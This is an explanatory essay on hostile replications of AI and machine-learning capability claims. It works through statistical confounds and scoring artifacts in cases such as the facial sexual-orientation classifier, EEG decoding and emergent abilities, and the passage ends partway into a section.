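# Hostile replications of striking AI capability claims, and what they teach evaluators

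## What a hostile replication is, and how much its result should count

A hostile replication is a re-test of a claim by people who expect the claim to fail or would gain if it did. The phrase has no settled technical meaning. Social scientists who study the practice write of "adversarial" replication, or just of sceptics, and they disagree about what counts as a replication. "Hostile" refers to the testers' expectations and incentives, and does not imply that they are rude or dishonest.

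Most of the disputed claims in artificial intelligence (AI) concern capabilities. A company or research group reports that a system has passed a professional exam, found a flaw in widely used software or helped someone with the steps towards a biological weapon, and somebody else doubts it. Many of these systems are language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions, write code and carry on a conversation. Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Developers and governments use such results to decide which models to release and what safeguards to require, so overstating or understating a capability can lead to bad decisions.

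Skeptics re-test claims in different ways. Some remove a cue that they think produced the score. Others rescore the same outputs, write new questions, check the answer key or use a fairer comparison. Still others add a control group, or try harder to bring out an ability that someone has said is absent.

### From the neutral student to the commercial rival

Replications vary in how hostile they are. *Replication controversies* (2014), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, defends a neutral attitude: replication "can, and should, be a way to confirm a finding". Its example is the Stroop effect, the delay when people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The effect is so large and regular that, according to the post, any reasonable re-test should succeed, and running one isn't disrespectful.

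A student who repeats a published study for a degree has little stake in the result, since the thesis is due either way. One such student re-ran a much-publicised study that claimed to read sexual orientation from photographs of faces. A critic who has publicly called the claim wrong has more at stake, and loses face if it holds up. A commercial rival has the most at stake, because a failed claim may be worth money to it. The security company AISLE, which has its own system for finding software flaws, was in roughly this position when it re-tested another company's claims about the same task.

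The scale also runs the other way, to colleagues and friends of the original authors. Bouyamourn (2024), in *Collusive and Adversarial Replication*, built a formal model of what friendship does to checking. In the model a researcher knows whether an effect is real and can misreport it. A possible replicator then decides whether to pay a cost κ to check. Confirming the paper earns a reward χ and debunking it earns a larger reward of 1, but the replicator also has a tie to the researcher, θ, somewhere between 0 and 1. The replicator gains θ if the researcher's work stands and loses θ if it falls. If researchers report an effect whether or not there is one, and a share β of the effects under study are real, checking pays only when

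θ ≤ 1/2 + (βχ − κ) / (2(1 − β)).

If β = 0.30, χ = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, the cutoff is about 0.54, and anyone closer to the researcher than that doesn't check the paper. When such ties are common enough, misreporting becomes the researcher's best strategy, because probably nobody will check. In the basic version of the model, any check that is run reveals the truth, so friends do harm by not checking. Real friends can also check too leniently, which the model leaves out.

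### Score, explanation and ability

A capability claim usually combines three things: the measured score, an explanation of how the system got it, and the general ability that readers take the score to demonstrate. A re-test can confirm the score but refute the explanation, which leaves the claim of general ability without support.

This happened to several attempts to forecast civil wars. *What is a claim in ML-oriented research*, a post signed only "Jessica" on the same Columbia blog, describes how Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed political science papers that claimed good results for machine learning. Twelve papers came with code and data and tested their models on data held back from training. Four of the twelve claimed that machine learning beat logistic regression, an older and simpler statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan re-ran all four and got the same ranking of models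 every time.

Kapoor and Narayanan also found leakage in all four papers, meaning that the models had received information they should not have had about the test data or the outcome. One paper had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, including 95% of the missing values in the test set, so the test set carried over patterns from the training data. Another had used variables that stood in for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan removed those variables, the machine-learning models could not beat the rule that a country at war last year will be at war this year. After all the corrections, machine learning stayed ahead in only one of the four papers. The scores were reproducible, but the claim that the newer methods had picked up patterns invisible to the older one was wrong in the other three. None of the errors could be seen in the text of the papers.

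Scores can be less reliable than they look. Studies that sort cases into two groups often report the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC is the area under a curve, and one of the civil-war papers compared its models using smoothed curves, based on only 11 outbreaks of war. Smoothing changed the AUC by as much as the gap between the paper's best and worst results.

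### Why running the same test again is not enough

An exact re-run keeps the original procedure, including the code and scoring. A reanalysis uses the original data or outputs and collects nothing new. A third kind of replication changes the design. *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*, by Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues, classifies replications in the social sciences similarly. It separates work on existing data from work on new data, and divides the latter into direct replications, which keep the original design and analysis, and conceptual ones.

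Researchers disagree about where direct replication ends and conceptual replication begins. *Replication Studies*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives the example of an effect first found in Germany and tested again in the Netherlands. A researcher who sees no relevant difference between the countries would call this a direct replication, while one who does see a difference would call it conceptual. The chapter recommends that researchers write down where they expect the effect to hold. Without such a statement, both sides can argue afterwards about whether the second test was the same as the first, as often happens in AI.

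An exact re-run protects well against luck but poorly against artifacts, which are results produced by the way a test was built or scored and not by the ability claimed. The re-run builds and scores the test in the same way, so it can reproduce the artifact. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, started from such a case. An automated search for a better "harness" (the prompts, token limits and answer-reading code around a model) for a small language model tuned on data about ageing found a "rescue" that raised the score, and the gain held up on a second batch of questions. Audits then found two problems. In a corrected re-evaluation, the starting setup produced no readable answer on any of 556 questions, and the rescue's gain came from making answers readable. More seriously, the program that sent each question to the model had also sent the correct answer, disguised as an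 earlier reply. Repeating the test through that program could not have exposed the mistake, since every call carried it, but checks on the inputs, on prompt length and against trivial baselines did.

Xu and Chen then planted six defects in a test pipeline, one at a time. Some were scoring errors, and others affected the prompt, the sample, the starting setup or the version of the model. For each defect, they tested whether a second sample run through the same faulty pipeline would show the same distortion. They counted it as the same if it exceeded five percentage points on both samples, went in the same direction, and differed by less than five points between them. Of the 20 combinations of defect and model that they could evaluate, 9 met this standard, 4 failed it and 7 were inconclusive.

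Seven of those nine were almost certain in advance. One defect, for example, counted every unreadable reply as an "A", which adds points wherever the right answer is A and will do so again on any similar sample. The two informative cases both involved a fault in the answer key. In one, the fault replaced the reference answer on about a fifth of the questions and lowered the model's score by 9.7 points on the first sample and 9.0 on the second, so a second team would have confirmed the wrong number almost exactly. The four failures don't mean that a re-run would have caught the defect, because a distortion could fail the standard just by being small or by changing size. The experiment used four models and one pool of questions, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it occurs in general.

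The civil-war papers had a similar problem. Some reused data in which earlier authors had filled in missing values badly, so they inherited the error while appearing to confirm the results independently.

### Putting numbers on it

A reader can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a re-test should change their opinion, once they have estimated how often this kind of tester would confirm a true claim and how often a false one. The odds on the claim after the re-test equal the odds before it, multiplied by the probability of the result if the claim is true and divided by its probability if the claim is false.

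A re-test of a claim can be judged like a diagnostic test in medicine, by its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of true claims that the re-test confirms, and specificity is the share of false claims that it doesn't confirm. Suppose a hostile tester confirms 70% of true claims and 5% of false ones, giving a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. A friendly tester confirms 90% of true claims but also 40% of false ones. Suppose also that a reader initially gives the claim a probability of 0.30. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any record of actual re-tests.

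| Tester | Confirms a true claim | Confirms a false claim | Belief after confirmation | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 70% | 5% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Friendly | 90% | 40% | 0.49 | 0.07 |

If 300 of a thousand such claims are true, the hostile tester confirms 210 of them and 35 of the 700 false ones, so 210 of its 245 confirmations are right (0.86). The friendly tester confirms 270 true claims and 280 false ones, so slightly under half of its confirmations are right (0.49). Among failed re-tests, the hostile tester wrongly rejects 90 true claims out of 755 (0.12), and the friendly tester 30 out of 450 (0.07). The hostile tester's confirmations therefore count for more than the friendly tester's, but its failed re-tests count for less.

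With the other inputs fixed, a sceptic's confirmation counts for more than a friend's unless the sceptic confirms fewer than about 11% of true claims. A much smaller change in that rate would reverse the conclusion about failures. If the sceptic confirmed more than about 84% of true claims, the sceptic's failures would count for more than the friend's. The conclusion about failures therefore depends on sceptics being noticeably worse than friends at confirming true claims.

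The 5% figure also needs to be justified each time, because it assumes that the hostile tester looks for the artifact. A sceptic who only repeats the original pipeline may be as likely to confirm a false claim as a true one, in which case the confirmation leaves the probability at 0.30, however hostile the tester is. The probability also applies to only one layer of the claim at a time. Reproducing a score raises the probability that the score is real, but may not raise the probability that the explanation is correct.

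### Sceptics make choices too

A competent sceptic can miss a true effect more often than a friendly replicator would, because a replication involves many of the same choices as an original study, and a bad choice can lose a real effect. The "degrees of freedom" in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien, 2019) are the choices that replicators can make about design and analysis. The psychologist John Protzko has a blunter term, "null-hacking", for the pursuit of a null result by someone who wants one. It is the reverse of p-hacking, in which original researchers try analyses until one gives a statistically significant effect.

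A replication can fail because of its design alone. Bryan and colleagues cite a study of charitable giving in which researchers mailed letters asking for donations, and 11.8% of recipients gave. The replicators sent a mass email instead, and fewer than 0.002% gave. Hardly anyone had engaged with any version of the message, so comparing the versions tested very little.

Their main example is a dispute in which they took part. In 2011 Bryan and other colleagues reported that people who answered survey questions about "being a voter" shortly before an election turned out at a higher rate than people who answered questions about "voting". Alan Gerber and colleagues, open critics of the finding, tested it on a sample more than 14 times as large and saw no effect. But they ran the test before the August primaries of 2014, nearly half of which had only one candidate, and the original theory applied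 only to elections that people cared about. Gerber's group tried again in 2015, with 3,078 participants and more prominent races, and again reported no effect.

Bryan and colleagues reanalysed the second data set. The replicators' main statistical model adjusted for 95 other variables, many of them near-duplicates, and about 7% of participants had a disproportionate influence on its estimate. Bryan and colleagues ran 1,200 versions of the model, including ones with the replicators' own choices. The median estimate was a rise in turnout of 2.9 percentage points, and 507 versions gave a significant positive effect. When they randomly shuffled who had received which wording, they got that many significant results only 3.4% of the time. Among people surveyed one or two days before the election, the effect appeared in 216 of 218 versions, and the two exceptions used the replicators' exact set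 of variables.

Bryan and colleagues make a strong case that the null result depended on the sceptics' choices, but a weaker case that the wording works. They say they are not impartial, and their paper is in effect a hostile re-test of a re-test. They counted only effects in the predicted direction, which is defensible, but their simplest result (a p-value of 0.036 for people surveyed the day before) would be 0.072 under the more common two-sided test, missing the usual 0.05 threshold. They also settled on the one-or-two-day window after analysing the data.

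Other evidence suggests this worry should not be exaggerated. *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect* (Protzko and Schooler, 2020) looked at five studies with 100 replications between them and found no sign that more prominent researchers got larger effects, which is evidence against blaming failures on less able replicators. Bryan and colleagues want readers to presume that replicators have as strong an incentive to contradict a finding as the original authors had to make one, and they cite an early working paper on how replications get published. The finished article, *Publication Biases in Replication Studies* (Berinsky, Druckman and Yamamoto, 2020), only partly supports them. Political science professors who judged hypothetical papers showed a "gotcha bias" in favour of replications that contradict the original, but it was notably smaller than the familiar bias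 in favour of significant results. The experiment measured judgements about publication, not what replicators do with their data, but it gives some reason to discount a sceptic's failure less than an enthusiast's success.

Bryan and colleagues propose that replicators write the analysis plan with the original authors before anyone sees the data, and that they run each version of the analysis where the two sides can't agree. The two sides may well still disagree afterward, but readers can at least see which choice the disagreement depends on.

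## Removing the suspected cue: classifiers that read faces and brain signals

A classifier, a program that sorts cases into groups, will use any feature of its training data that helps. If one group's photographs are brighter, it can sort them by brightness instead of anatomy. Brightness is then a confound, a feature that varies with what the model is supposed to predict and lets it succeed for the wrong reason. An exact re-run leaves the confound in place, so a sceptic has to alter the data to test for it.

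A sceptic can train a model on the suspected cue alone to see whether that cue is enough to produce the score. They can also delete the cue, or balance the data so that both groups show it equally often, and train again to see whether the model needed it. The two tests can give different answers because cues overlap. A model that can no longer use beards, for example, may get much the same information from hairstyles or lighting. This overlap also means that the difference between two scores doesn't measure how much beards contributed.

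### A score and a theory about hormones

In 2018 Wang and Kosinski published a paper arguing that a neural network can tell gay from straight people in photographs better than human judges can. They collected 35,326 photographs of white users from a US dating site, where people state which sex they want to meet. They turned each face into 4,096 numbers using VGG-Face, a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise the same person in different pictures. They then compressed those numbers and fitted a logistic regression to them, without training a new network.

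With one photograph per person, the AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five photographs, it rose to 0.91 and 0.83. Human judges who saw the same pictures scored 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women. The AUC measures ranking, so 0.81 doesn't mean the model labels 81% of men correctly. Press coverage and some of the researchers' own summaries nevertheless call the figure "accuracy".

Wang and Kosinski based their explanation on a second model, which used only the positions of points around the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. With the outline of the face alone, it reached an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women. People can't easily change the shape of their jaw by grooming, so Wang and Kosinski took this result as a sign of real anatomical differences. They linked these differences to prenatal hormone theory, which attributes same-sex attraction to unusual hormone exposure before birth and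 predicts more feminine faces in gay men and more masculine ones in gay women.

Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?*, a case study from a course on spotting bad quantitative arguments, accepted the score but disputed the paper's conclusions from it. The computer had trained on thousands of labelled faces, while the human judges had no practice, so its higher score didn't show that it could detect features invisible to people. People may see the same cues but combine them badly. The case study also quoted an early version of the paper as claiming "strong support" for the hormone theory on the basis of average outlines from self-chosen dating photographs.

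Kosinski and Wang later played down what their paper said about the origins of sexual orientation. In *Author Note*, a long reply to critics last updated in March 2022, they insist that the study "is not about sexual orientation or its origins" and that consistency with a theory doesn't prove it. Yet *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (Gelman, Mattson and Simpson, 2018) quotes the paper as aiming to "advance our understanding of the origins of sexual orientation".

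### Makeup, glasses and the angle of the camera

The most detailed rival explanation came from *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, by two Google researchers, Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell, and the Princeton psychologist Todorov. The three had already published an essay against reading character from faces. They looked at the average faces in the original paper and saw differences unrelated to bone structure. The average straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow, while the average lesbian didn't, and the average gay man had glasses.

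They then put 77 yes/no questions to 8,000 Americans through an online work platform. Straight women used eyeshadow much more than lesbians did. Gay men and lesbians wore glasses more than straight people did, and more often said they liked how they looked in them. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75% more likely than those attracted to men to have a beard, goatee or moustache. But among men in their forties, some of those attracted to men had just as much facial hair. The critics thought this pointed to fashion, since an effect of prenatal hormones shouldn't disappear in one age group.

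The critics also tested these cues on their own, using survey answers. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, a rule that used only their answers about eyeshadow picked correctly 63% of the time, with a coin flip when the answers matched. A simple model that added six questions, about makeup, hair length, coloured lipstick, glasses and outdoor work, reached 70%, against a comparable figure of 71% for the photograph classifier. Height, one of the few physical differences in the survey, gave 51%.

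This is good evidence that presentation could produce the women's score, but weaker evidence that it did, because the survey contained no photographs. The critics gave no matching figure for men, for whom the original score was higher.

Makeup can't explain the results of a model given only facial outlines, so the critics proposed camera angle. A photograph taken from slightly below enlarges the chin, shortens the nose and shrinks the forehead. If straight men tend to hold the phone low and straight women tend to hold it high, their faces will seem to differ in shape. Kosinski and Wang answer that VGG-Face was a safeguard against such effects, since a network that recognises people across pictures should not be affected by temporary details. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report an experiment by Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, which showed that the network's output retains information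 about expression and pose. One classifier White trained on that output distinguished happy from neutral expressions 92% of the time, and another identified every right-facing head among 576 test images.

Kosinski and Wang also point to a test on Facebook photographs, which they say gave comparable accuracy. Gelman and colleagues say the classifier worked less well there. They also note how the researchers chose the roughly 900 men: the gay men had liked at least two pages with names such as "I love being gay". Men who advertise their orientation on Facebook may well signal it in their photographs too.

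The critics' account of human judges is also open to dispute. The critics cite studies in which people did no better than chance once researchers controlled pose, lighting, glasses and makeup. *Evidence for the absence of stimulus quality differences*, a reply to one such study, counts roughly 22 articles since 2007 in which people did better than chance when judging photographs of faces or single facial features.

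### New photographs, blurred and masked

Leuner (2018) built a new set of 20,910 dating-site photographs of people from many countries for *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria. The rebuilt classifier reached an AUC of 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women from one photograph. The model given only facial landmarks reached 0.62 and 0.72.

Prediction was possible again, but the results followed a different pattern. The original model did better on men, while Leuner's did better on women. The outline of the face, which the argument for anatomy had relied on heavily, was among the best predictors in the original study. In the thesis it was the worst predictor for women and near the bottom for men. Leuner suggests that some transgender women in the data, listed as straight, may have made the women's groups easier to separate, but that wouldn't explain why the outline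 predicted so poorly.

Leuner then tried to isolate colour by shrinking each cropped face to a grid of five by five pixels, which leaves 25 blocks of colour and no visible nose, eyes or jaw. A model trained on these grids scored 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women, as good as the landmark model. The grids may still show dark hair at the edges or the rough width of a head, so this isn't purely a test of colour. But the result shows that a model can reach a respectable score with almost none of the facial detail that the anatomical explanation relies on.

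Leuner's method of collecting photographs created its own confound. All the photographs of straight users came from one general dating site, while more than 90% of the photographs of gay users that he downloaded came from two other sites, one for gay men and one for gay women. If the sites compressed or resized pictures differently, a model could score well by detecting which site a picture came from. Leuner mentions compression as a possible cause but didn't test it. Comparing only users of the general site would have removed this confound but left a much smaller sample.

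A later replication used a single US dating site for everyone, which does remove the suspected cue. Dawei Wang reported it in a Northwestern University dissertation, *Where Do We Come From?* (2022), and in the same journal as the original paper, as *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022). (Dawei Wang is not the Wang of the original study, though the dissertation thanks Kosinski among the editors and reviewers of Dawei Wang's papers.) After balancing the groups for age and number of photographs, Dawei Wang got an AUC of 0.66 for men and 0.70 for women.

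In one of the dissertation's checks, a model that used only 12 attributes from commercial face-analysis software, including smiling, glasses and head angle, scored 0.55 for men and 0.61 for women. Dawei Wang then covered the middle of every photograph with a rectangle and enlarged the rectangle in 29 steps. Prediction stayed above chance at every step, even when only a thin border with 3.3% of the picture remained. Blurring gave a similar result, and prediction from a single pixel of the picture's average colour was still above chance.

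| Study | What the model or judge saw | AUC, men | AUC, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski | One photograph | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Wang and Kosinski | One photograph, human judges | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Leuner | One photograph | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Leuner | Facial landmarks only | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Leuner | 25 blocks of colour | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Dawei Wang | All of a person's photographs, scores averaged | 0.66 | 0.70 |
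| Dawei Wang | 12 attributes such as smiling and glasses | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The dissertation sometimes overstates these effects. It calls an AUC of 0.62 for blurred pictures of women a "huge" effect, with a standardised difference of 2.36. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.62 puts their averages only about 0.43 standard deviations apart, so 2.36 must measure something else. Classification from one pixel beat chance but was far from accurate enough to identify individuals.

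Dawei Wang's masks and blurs show that the edges and the lighting contain usable information, but not that the original classifier used it. Kosinski and Wang had cropped out most of the background, and they cite heat maps in which their model responded mainly to the face.

### Where the critics guessed wrong

Facial hair mattered little to the classifier's performance on men. It was a plausible cue because 57% of straight men in Leuner's data had it, compared with 44% of gay men. But when Leuner balanced the groups so that half of each had facial hair, the AUC for men only fell from 0.68 to 0.67.

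He reports the same result for glasses, but that test had almost no power. Gay and straight men in his data wore glasses equally often (about 20%), so there was no cue for balancing to remove. Among women, 20% of gay women and 4% of straight women wore glasses, which left too few straight women with glasses to run the test. Nobody in this dispute has retrained a classifier after removing makeup, the critics' best predictor for women.

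The evidence on camera angle is mixed. Leuner's abstract says that head pose "is not correlated with sexual orientation", but his results list correlations of up to 0.16, most of them statistically significant. The critics' theory was about pitch, the up-and-down angle, which had a correlation of 0.10 for women and 0.03 for men. On the same bell-curve assumption, those correspond to AUCs of about 0.56 and 0.52. Sideways tilt in men, at 0.16, corresponds to about 0.59, which is not trivial compared with the full score of 0.68. Leuner discarded steeply angled photographs before measuring these correlations, but the original study did too, so critics can't attribute the weak correlations to that filter. Pitch looks too weak to explain the men's score by itself. All three angles together might explain more, but he didn't train a model on them.

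Leuner also ran his models on portraits that the critics had taken of themselves to show how glasses, makeup, facial hair and angle can change a face. Every model gave both pictures of the same person the same label, but so would a model that labelled everyone straight. The thesis puts the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 512, which assumes that the three models are independent, even though all three were tested on the same six photographs.

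Both sides mistook a difference in the brightness of the photos for a difference in skin tone. The average gay man's face was brighter in the original study, and Wang and Kosinski raised the possibility that testosterone darkens skin. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues answered that straight men were 29% more likely to work outdoors, and so more likely to have a tan. Dawei Wang separated the face from the background and found that gay men's pictures were brighter in both, by about the same amount. Neither hormones nor a tan can explain the difference in the backgrounds. Lighting, filters or the choice of location fit better, although the difference in brightness was small.

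By 2022, it was fairly well established that dating photographs contain a signal, though the scores for men were well below the original 0.81. The hormonal explanation had gained no support. There was some support for the general idea that presentation matters, but several of the specific cues critics proposed had failed or had not been tested. Kosinski and Wang list both replications as successes, which is fair for the claim that prediction is possible. Dawei Wang, however, offers the results as an "alternate narrative" to the hormonal one.

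The original paper's stated purpose was to warn about privacy, and that warning applies whether or not the signal comes from facial anatomy. If anything, a signal spread across lighting and background is harder to hide, because covering the face won't remove it. But a signal that comes from how people present themselves on dating sites may be much weaker in passport photographs or security camera footage, and none of these studies tested that.

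### A reanalysis that remains unresolved

On 6 December 2024 the statistician Andrew Gelman published a more serious challenge, this time to the score itself. His Columbia blog post *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* shares a document from an anonymous psychologist whose collaborator had reanalysed the data and code that Wang and Kosinski put online.

The reanalysts could not reproduce the paper's participant counts. The original authors had trimmed their full collection to balance age and group size, a step they described as partly random. The reanalysts shuffled the full collection five million times and trimmed it after each shuffle. They always got 3,994 to 4,110 gay men and 3,760 to 3,846 lesbians, while the paper reports 3,947 and 3,441. With a later version of the online files, the counts no longer varied between shuffles but still didn't match the paper.

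The reanalysts also shuffled the later version once and re-ran the classifier. Every AUC came out below 0.57.

The anonymous psychologist suspects manipulation, but Gelman doubted that a deliberate ordering of the data was the only possible explanation for the counts. He did agree that the dataset didn't seem to have come together quite as the paper described. He wrote that he had neither examined the raw data nor run the code.

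The shared files are also an altered version of the original data. According to a note in the code, the authors removed some variables, reordered the numbers describing each face and added "a small amount of random noise" to protect the people in the photographs. They expected results to be "minimally different" from the paper's, but the fall from 0.81 to below 0.57 is far larger than that. The noise might explain some of the gap, but it can't explain the counts of people.

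The low AUC is also puzzling because the order of rows in a file should carry no information, so shuffling them should barely affect a sound analysis. The original score may have depended on the order, for example through which photographs ended up in training and which in testing. Or the reanalysts may have mistakenly separated faces from their labels when shuffling, which would push any classifier towards 0.5. Someone with the files could tell these apart by checking whether each face still had its own label after the shuffle.

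The authors' note was last updated more than two years before Gelman's post, so it doesn't help here. The two replications on new photographs make it likely that there was some signal, but they don't confirm the 0.81, which neither reached with a single photograph of a man. Until someone independent checks the code, the reanalysis gives good reason to distrust the exact figures in the original paper, but it is too weak to support an accusation.

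### What an AUC of 0.81 means for one person

Even if the original score is right, it comes from a test in which about half the people were gay. That makes the classifier look more useful than it would be in the general population, where the base rate (the share of people who are gay) is lower and a positive prediction is therefore more likely to be wrong.

An AUC has to become a yes-or-no rule before it can label anyone. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.81 allows a cutoff with 73% sensitivity and 73% specificity. The chance that a positive prediction is right is then

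(base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)).

In a group of 1,000 men of whom 50 (5%) are gay, the classifier would correctly flag about 37 of the gay men. It would also flag 27% of the 950 straight men, or about 257. Of the 294 men flagged, 37 would be gay, so a positive prediction would be right about 12% of the time.

Gelman and colleagues work through a similar example with a far better classifier, one that correctly classifies 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people. If 4% of the population is gay, 27% of the people it labels gay are gay. Even a classifier that identified every gay person would have to correctly classify about 96% of straight people before more than half of the people it labeled gay were gay.

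Kosinski and Wang reply that the cutoff can be set high rather than in the middle. In their example, with an AUC of 0.91 and 70 gay men among 1,000, the 100 men with the highest scores include 47 who are gay, and the top ten include nine. Someone who wanted to target a few people could pick them out with fair confidence but would miss the rest.

They are right about the arithmetic, but their example uses the best score in the paper, which needed five photographs of each man. With an AUC of 0.81 and a base rate of 5%, the same bell curves put only about five gay men in the top ten. That is ten times better than picking at random, but the other five or so would be straight. In a country that punishes homosexuality, being singled out could be dangerous for gay and straight men alike. The base rate therefore doesn't refute the privacy warning, though it does rule out the popular reading that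 a computer can tell from a stranger's photograph whether they are gay.

### Brain recordings that gave away the time

Unlike the dispute over faces, a dispute over brain recordings produced a test in which removing the confound also removed the signal. In 2017 Concetto Spampinato and colleagues reported that a neural network could identify what kind of object a person was looking at from their EEG, a recording of electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp.

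Volunteers saw the pictures in blocks, with many of one kind of object in a row, such as dogs, and then many of another, such as pianos. EEG signals drift over a session as electrodes settle and people tire, so a recording from the dog block will resemble others made within a few minutes of it, whatever was on the screen. The researchers had divided the recordings so that every test example came from a block that also supplied many training examples. A network could therefore classify a recording correctly by detecting when it was made.

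Li and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, tried both versions of the check. They first removed the cue by dividing the data so that no block appeared in both training and testing, and accuracy fell to chance. They then isolated the cue with recordings in which the labels changed from block to block but had nothing to do with the pictures in each block. Accuracy was nearly perfect.

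They also couldn't replicate the original result when they showed pictures of different kinds in rapid, mixed order. Very slow voltage changes, which the original group had not filtered out, made the problem worse. The results also didn't depend on how the signal changed over time within a recording, which is odd if the network was picking up the brain's unfolding response to a picture.

The original group replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They argued that recordings resemble each other over a few seconds but not over minutes, so drift should help a classifier little across a whole block. They also objected to the mixed-order experiment because showing different pictures in quick succession can suppress the brain signals a classifier needs. When they ran their own rapid experiment and gave the recordings meaningless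 block labels, they found that accuracy was inflated by less than 10%, compared with the roughly 50% they attribute to their critics' version.

The objection to rapid presentation is reasonable. A classifier might fail on mixed pictures because the test had weakened a real signal, just as badly designed replications in psychology could lose a real effect. But the objection doesn't explain the result with separate blocks, where Li and colleagues kept the speed of the pictures the same and changed which recordings went into training and testing. If the network had learned how seeing a dog affects the EEG, it should have recognised some of that effect in a new block of dog pictures.

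The disagreement over 10% and 50% also suggests that the size of the leak varies with equipment, filtering and procedure, so a small leak in one laboratory doesn't rule out a large one in another. Because performance falls to chance on new blocks, the high accuracy reported in 2017 can't count as evidence that EEG contains information about what people see, though a larger study or a better model might find some. In a fair test, researchers would show each kind of object in several blocks spread over the session, filter out the slow drift, and keep whole blocks back for testing.

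## Rescoring the same outputs: the dispute over emergent abilities

A sceptic can also leave the data and the model alone and change only the scoring rule, rescoring answers that models have already given to see whether the finding remains. If it disappears, the first rule must have helped produce it, because nothing else has changed. Rescoring takes few resources, and anyone with the saved outputs can do it. But a new rule can also hide a real change by measuring something else, so the sceptic has to show that both rules measure the same ability.

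The best-known use of this check is in a dispute over whether language models acquire some abilities suddenly as they get bigger.

### Absent in small models, present in large ones

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They measured size by the computation used in training or by the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA's scores did the same at 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

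Such a pattern can mislead even the people who build the models. The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word means the same thing in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause and suggested training a model with a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change.

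The claim has two parts, sharpness and unpredictability. Sharpness means that the performance curve stays flat near chance and then climbs steeply. Unpredictability means that someone who has tested only the small models can't foresee the climb, because extending a flat line gives another flat line. Someone who knows the formula behind a steep curve can predict it, and a gentle curve can be too noisy to forecast, so an argument against sharpness doesn't settle whether the ability is predictable.

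Wei and colleagues did not claim that the thresholds were fixed. On 14 of the more than 200 tasks in the BIG-Bench benchmark, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had not, perhaps because it had better training data.

They also anticipated the main objection, that a rule giving credit only for a perfect answer could make gradual progress on long answers look sudden. On six BIG-Bench tasks they tried a different measure, cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives the right answer a higher probability. The loss fell even while the ordinary scores stayed near chance, but they couldn't use it to predict where the jump would come. They thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps appeared on classification tasks too.

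### How steady progress turns into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the objection into a formula. A language model writes its answer as a string of tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. Suppose the right answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives a point only if every token is right, so

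exact-match score ≈ p × p × … × p = p^L.

A rule that counts mistakes gives a very different curve, because the average number of wrong tokens is about L × (1 − p). That number falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of 30 tokens, the two rules compare like this:

| Chance that each token is right | Average wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match score | Chance that 100 questions show no success |
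|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 9.0 | 0.002% | 99.8% |
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 0.12% | 88% |
| 0.90 | 3.0 | 4% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% | under 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% | under 0.1% |

Raising p from 0.70 to 0.80 removes three mistakes per answer but barely changes the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 removes slightly fewer mistakes but increases the score from 4% to 74%.

To bring in model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, following a power law, (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. Since p is the exponential of minus the loss,

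exact-match score ≈ exp(−L × (N/c)^α).

This curve has no break, but its graph looks much like the published examples of emergence when the answer is long, only a handful of model sizes are plotted, and the horizontal axis is logarithmic. The assumption that tokens are independent is false, as the paper acknowledges. In a sum, for instance, one missed carry can make several digits wrong.

The size of the test is a second source of artifacts, as the last column of the table shows. A test with 100 questions can't record a success rate between zero and 1%. If a model's true rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no successes is 0.999^100, or about 90%. The graph then shows a zero, which readers can easily mistake for a missing ability. At that rate, an evaluator would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Rescoring the saved outputs can't find an exact match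 they don't contain, so fixing this problem requires more questions.

### Sums, a survey of metrics and some deliberate jumps

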